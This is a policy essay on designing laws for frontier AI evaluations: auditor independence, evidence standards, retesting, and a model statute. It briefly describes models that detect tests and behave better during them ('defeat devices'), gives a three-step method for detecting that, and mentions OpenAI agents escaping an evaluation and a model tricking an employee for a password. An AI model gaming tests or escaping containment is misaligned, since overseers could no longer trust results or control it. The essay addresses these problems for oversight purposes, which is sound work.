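Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a company's network by finding flaws in its software. The model may fail to get in that way but still be able to get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password. The developer would then be wrong to conclude from the test that the network is safe from the model.

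Seven more assumptions concern forecasts of what future models will do. One is that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

Publishing these assumptions makes it harder for officials to equate AI risk with whatever the tests cover, because anyone can see what the developer left out. Developers would have much to disclose. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of what they measured or had no definition, and almost half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

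Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development if a developer couldn't adequately justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified today, especially for models that act on their own. Applied strictly, their rule would stop much of the work on frontier models, which is a major drawback unless one already thinks that work should stop. But they also think evaluations are worth running without such justifications, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe. A legislature could adopt that milder rule and deny a poorly justified pass any weight in court or in advertising.

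### Deciding in advance what a bad result means

If a law requires no action after a bad test result, legislators can claim to have dealt with a danger when they have only required companies to report it. New York's law has this weakness. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, but it may release a model after a dangerous test result unless its own framework forbids it. The European Code of Practice is stricter, because companies that sign it may not release a model until they judge its risks acceptable.

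The law also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose it requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a tester finds no failures in 300 trials. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the model meets the limit. Counting an unclear result as a failure gives the developer a reason to pay for a large test, while counting it as a pass makes a small test the developer's best choice.

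This will sometimes delay a safe model. It also makes a bad result worse for developers, so they will care more about who runs the test.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

On July 6, 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Unlike the White House Accord, the law defines independence in some detail. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has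 published.

The developer still picks the auditor, though, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The audits also use the company's own criteria. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards."

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Under their proposal, auditors could choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, similar to the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations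 that evaluate AI and could gain business from audits, but some of these rules would also restrict them.

Payment is harder to fix. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. New York already charges large developers a proportional share of its regulator's costs, so a state could pay auditors the same way and assign them itself. At the least, a developer should have to disclose what it has paid for. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI released o3, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score.

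Rules like these make audits less likely to become the ritual Power described. They also broaden what gets tested, because, as UK AISI, the British testing institute, points out, an evaluator without a conflict of interest is freer to choose which risks to examine. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and every rule that disqualifies some of them worsens the shortage. Deep access also increases the chance of a leak.

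### Comparing the test with real use

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognized a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars polluted far more. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the US Environmental Protection Agency charged the company with violations in 2015. Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

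Ferrara (2026) argues in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that AI regulators should make similar comparisons. American and European law already prohibits "defeat devices" in cars. Under Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if something distinguishes a test from real use, the system's behavior changes without disclosure, and the change makes the test result look better. In one of the paper's examples, from April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model briefly placed second in a chatbot ranking, but Meta had released a different version to the public.

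A regulator could make the comparison in three steps:

1. The evaluator measures how often the model fails in the test.
2. The developer draws a random sample of real uses and removes personal data. The evaluator grades the sample by the same standard.
3. If the two rates differ, the evaluator runs the real requests again, with and without signs that they are part of a test.

Suppose the model fails 2 of 1,000 test requests (0.2%) and 80 of 10,000 real ones (0.8%). If the true rate were 0.8% in both settings, a test of that size would find two or fewer failures only about 1% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the real requests may be harder, so the third step is still needed. If the model fails less often when a request looks like a test, it is reacting to the test.

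Ferrara acknowledges that researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that models learn to do this in training. A regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the comparison would also expose a test that was just unrepresentative.

Reading samples of people's conversations with an AI system keeps a good test score from becoming the only evidence that officials look at. But it intrudes on people's privacy, and it works poorly for catastrophes, which are too rare to show up in a sample. Judging an answer is also harder than measuring exhaust gas in a car emissions test.

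### Retesting after an incident

A test result can become misleading within weeks as a developer changes its model or people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and that the findings expire when those conditions end. A serious incident would lead to a new review.

New York has part of this arrangement. A state office must review the serious incidents that developers report, and it may also review reports from the public. But the law doesn't require anyone to test the model again after an incident. If it did, a regulator would need incident reports to run its testing program, and would be less likely to neglect them when money was short.

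A developer has a reason to hide an incident if reporting it leads to an expensive test. The penalty for hiding one should therefore exceed the cost of the test, and a report from a user or researcher should also be able to trigger a retest. New York's definition of an incident is also weak because, like California's, it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

### Asking the people affected

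People may disagree about what counts as a failure, for example about whether a benefits office's software treats applicants fairly. In such cases, a law can require developers to consult the people affected before anyone designs the test, as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended. Otherwise, testers may concentrate on the risks they notice themselves. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places.

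Cybersecurity teams already agree on targets and rules before an attack begins, and that stage would suit consultation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) covers 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported such a stage.

Consultation takes time, and the people who respond may not be typical of those affected. It also adds little to a test for biological weapons, where public discussion could reveal dangerous details. So legislators should require it mainly for harms that people can recognize from their own experience.

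### A review date for the test

Officials can easily keep relying on a test after it has stopped being useful. According to McGuireWoods (2025), California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year. New York's office will begin similar reports in 2028. Either state's legislature can ignore the recommendations.

If METR's figures for March 2025 and November 2026 are comparable, the length of tasks that public models can complete grew about sevenfold per year, so a test that is difficult at one annual review may be trivial by the next.

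A stronger rule would make each test result expire. If the regulator was late with a new method, the developer would still have to test its model and could no longer rely on an old pass. Frequent changes to the tests make it harder to compare models over time, so testers should keep some of the old questions.

### Rewriting a one-test clause

A bill might include this clause: "A developer shall conduct red teaming of a frontier model before releasing it." A developer could comply by having two employees attack the model for an afternoon, then release it the next morning even if they found that it helps with cyberattacks.

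Here is a version that uses the choices above. "The Office" is an imaginary regulator.

1. "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall have an outside evaluator test it, by red teaming and structured evaluation, for every risk on the Office's list. The Office shall consult affected people when it writes the list." The developer can no longer choose only convenient risks. Because the consultation concerns the list, it doesn't hold up every release.
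2. "The Office shall assign the evaluator and pay it from a fee on large developers. The developer shall provide the access that the evaluator needs, including to a version without safeguards. They shall agree in writing on permitted methods and on how to contain the model." This removes the commercial tie between evaluator and developer. The last sentence borrows from cybersecurity practice and responds to the OpenAI agents that escaped from an evaluation.
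3. "The developer shall publish the assumptions that connect the results to its claim of safety, and its reasons for them. The evaluator shall state which ones it finds unjustified." Readers can then judge how much a clean result is worth.
4. "The developer shall not release the model until the results meet the Office's standard of evidence for each risk." A bad result and an unclear one now have the same effect. No test can rule out a danger completely, so the Office has to decide how much evidence is enough.
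5. "Every three months after release, the developer shall give the evaluator a random sample of the model's uses, without personal data, to compare with the test." The original clause imposed no duties after release.
6. "The developer shall report a serious incident to the Office within 72 hours. The Office shall order a new test unless the incident has no bearing on the last one." Retesting becomes the normal response, and the Office needs a reason to skip it.
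7. "This section sets a minimum and does not limit any duty, right or remedy under other law. A court may consider a favorable result but shall not treat it as conclusive." The word "minimum" is there because of *Geier*.
8. "The Office shall revise its list and methods every year. A result expires after 12 months, and the developer shall test the model again if it is still in use." An old pass can't protect a developer's reputation indefinitely.

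The new clause would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the model's release, so legislators might also require a test before a company uses a model extensively in-house. The clause also doesn't replace an impact assessment by a welfare office or employer that uses the model, because the developer can't foresee every setting.

### Cost, small developers and responsibility

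For large developers, the cost of these measures is a minor problem. METR's review of Anthropic's research took about half of one person's working year. It covered only one kind of risk, but a company of Anthropic's size could pay for many such reviews. The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. A regulator with few evaluators can start with the savings clause, the rule on evidence and the expiry date, which need almost no staff.

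The effect on small developers is a better reason for caution. New York and Illinois apply their main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts small companies even if their models are dangerous. New York partly addresses this by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents, although its penalties apply only to the large ones. A legislature could exempt small companies from the fee and have the Office pay for their tests.

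With several checks in place, each party may also assume that another is responsible. A developer could blame an evaluator that missed a flaw, and the evaluator could blame the Office's list. The law should state that the developer remains responsible for its model whatever the evaluator finds. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act would let the court hold the business that used its system liable in its place.

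The remaining objection is that a bill with many requirements gives opponents more to attack and may never become law, as happened with SB 1047. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, recalled concerns that SB 1047's audits were too strict and its penalties too heavy. But the Illinois bill, which also requires an audit, passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, MeriTalk reported.

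### Starting with one good test

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modeled substantially on California's and New York's. The main addition was an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the states' other requirements nearly identical, and OpenAI had endorsed this shared approach. California's legislature had dropped an audit due in 2030 from SB 53, and ten months later Illinois enacted one due in 2028.

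This is the best evidence for passing one modest requirement first and building on it. Once companies are used to publishing frameworks, auditing those frameworks is a smaller step, and evaluators have had time to learn how to do it. The evidence is limited because concern about AI was also growing, and neither California nor New York has added an audit requirement.

A gradual approach can also block lawsuits. In *Geier*, the court barred the suit partly because the government had planned to phase in safety devices. A federal law that overrode state rules would be even riskier, because a state could no longer add to another state's law as Illinois did.

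A first law can be short, but it should include the savings clause and incident reporting, because both impose little burden and may be hard to win later. It should also set dates for the next steps. Illinois included its 2028 audit in its 2026 law, so the audit will begin unless legislators vote to stop it or Congress overrides the law.
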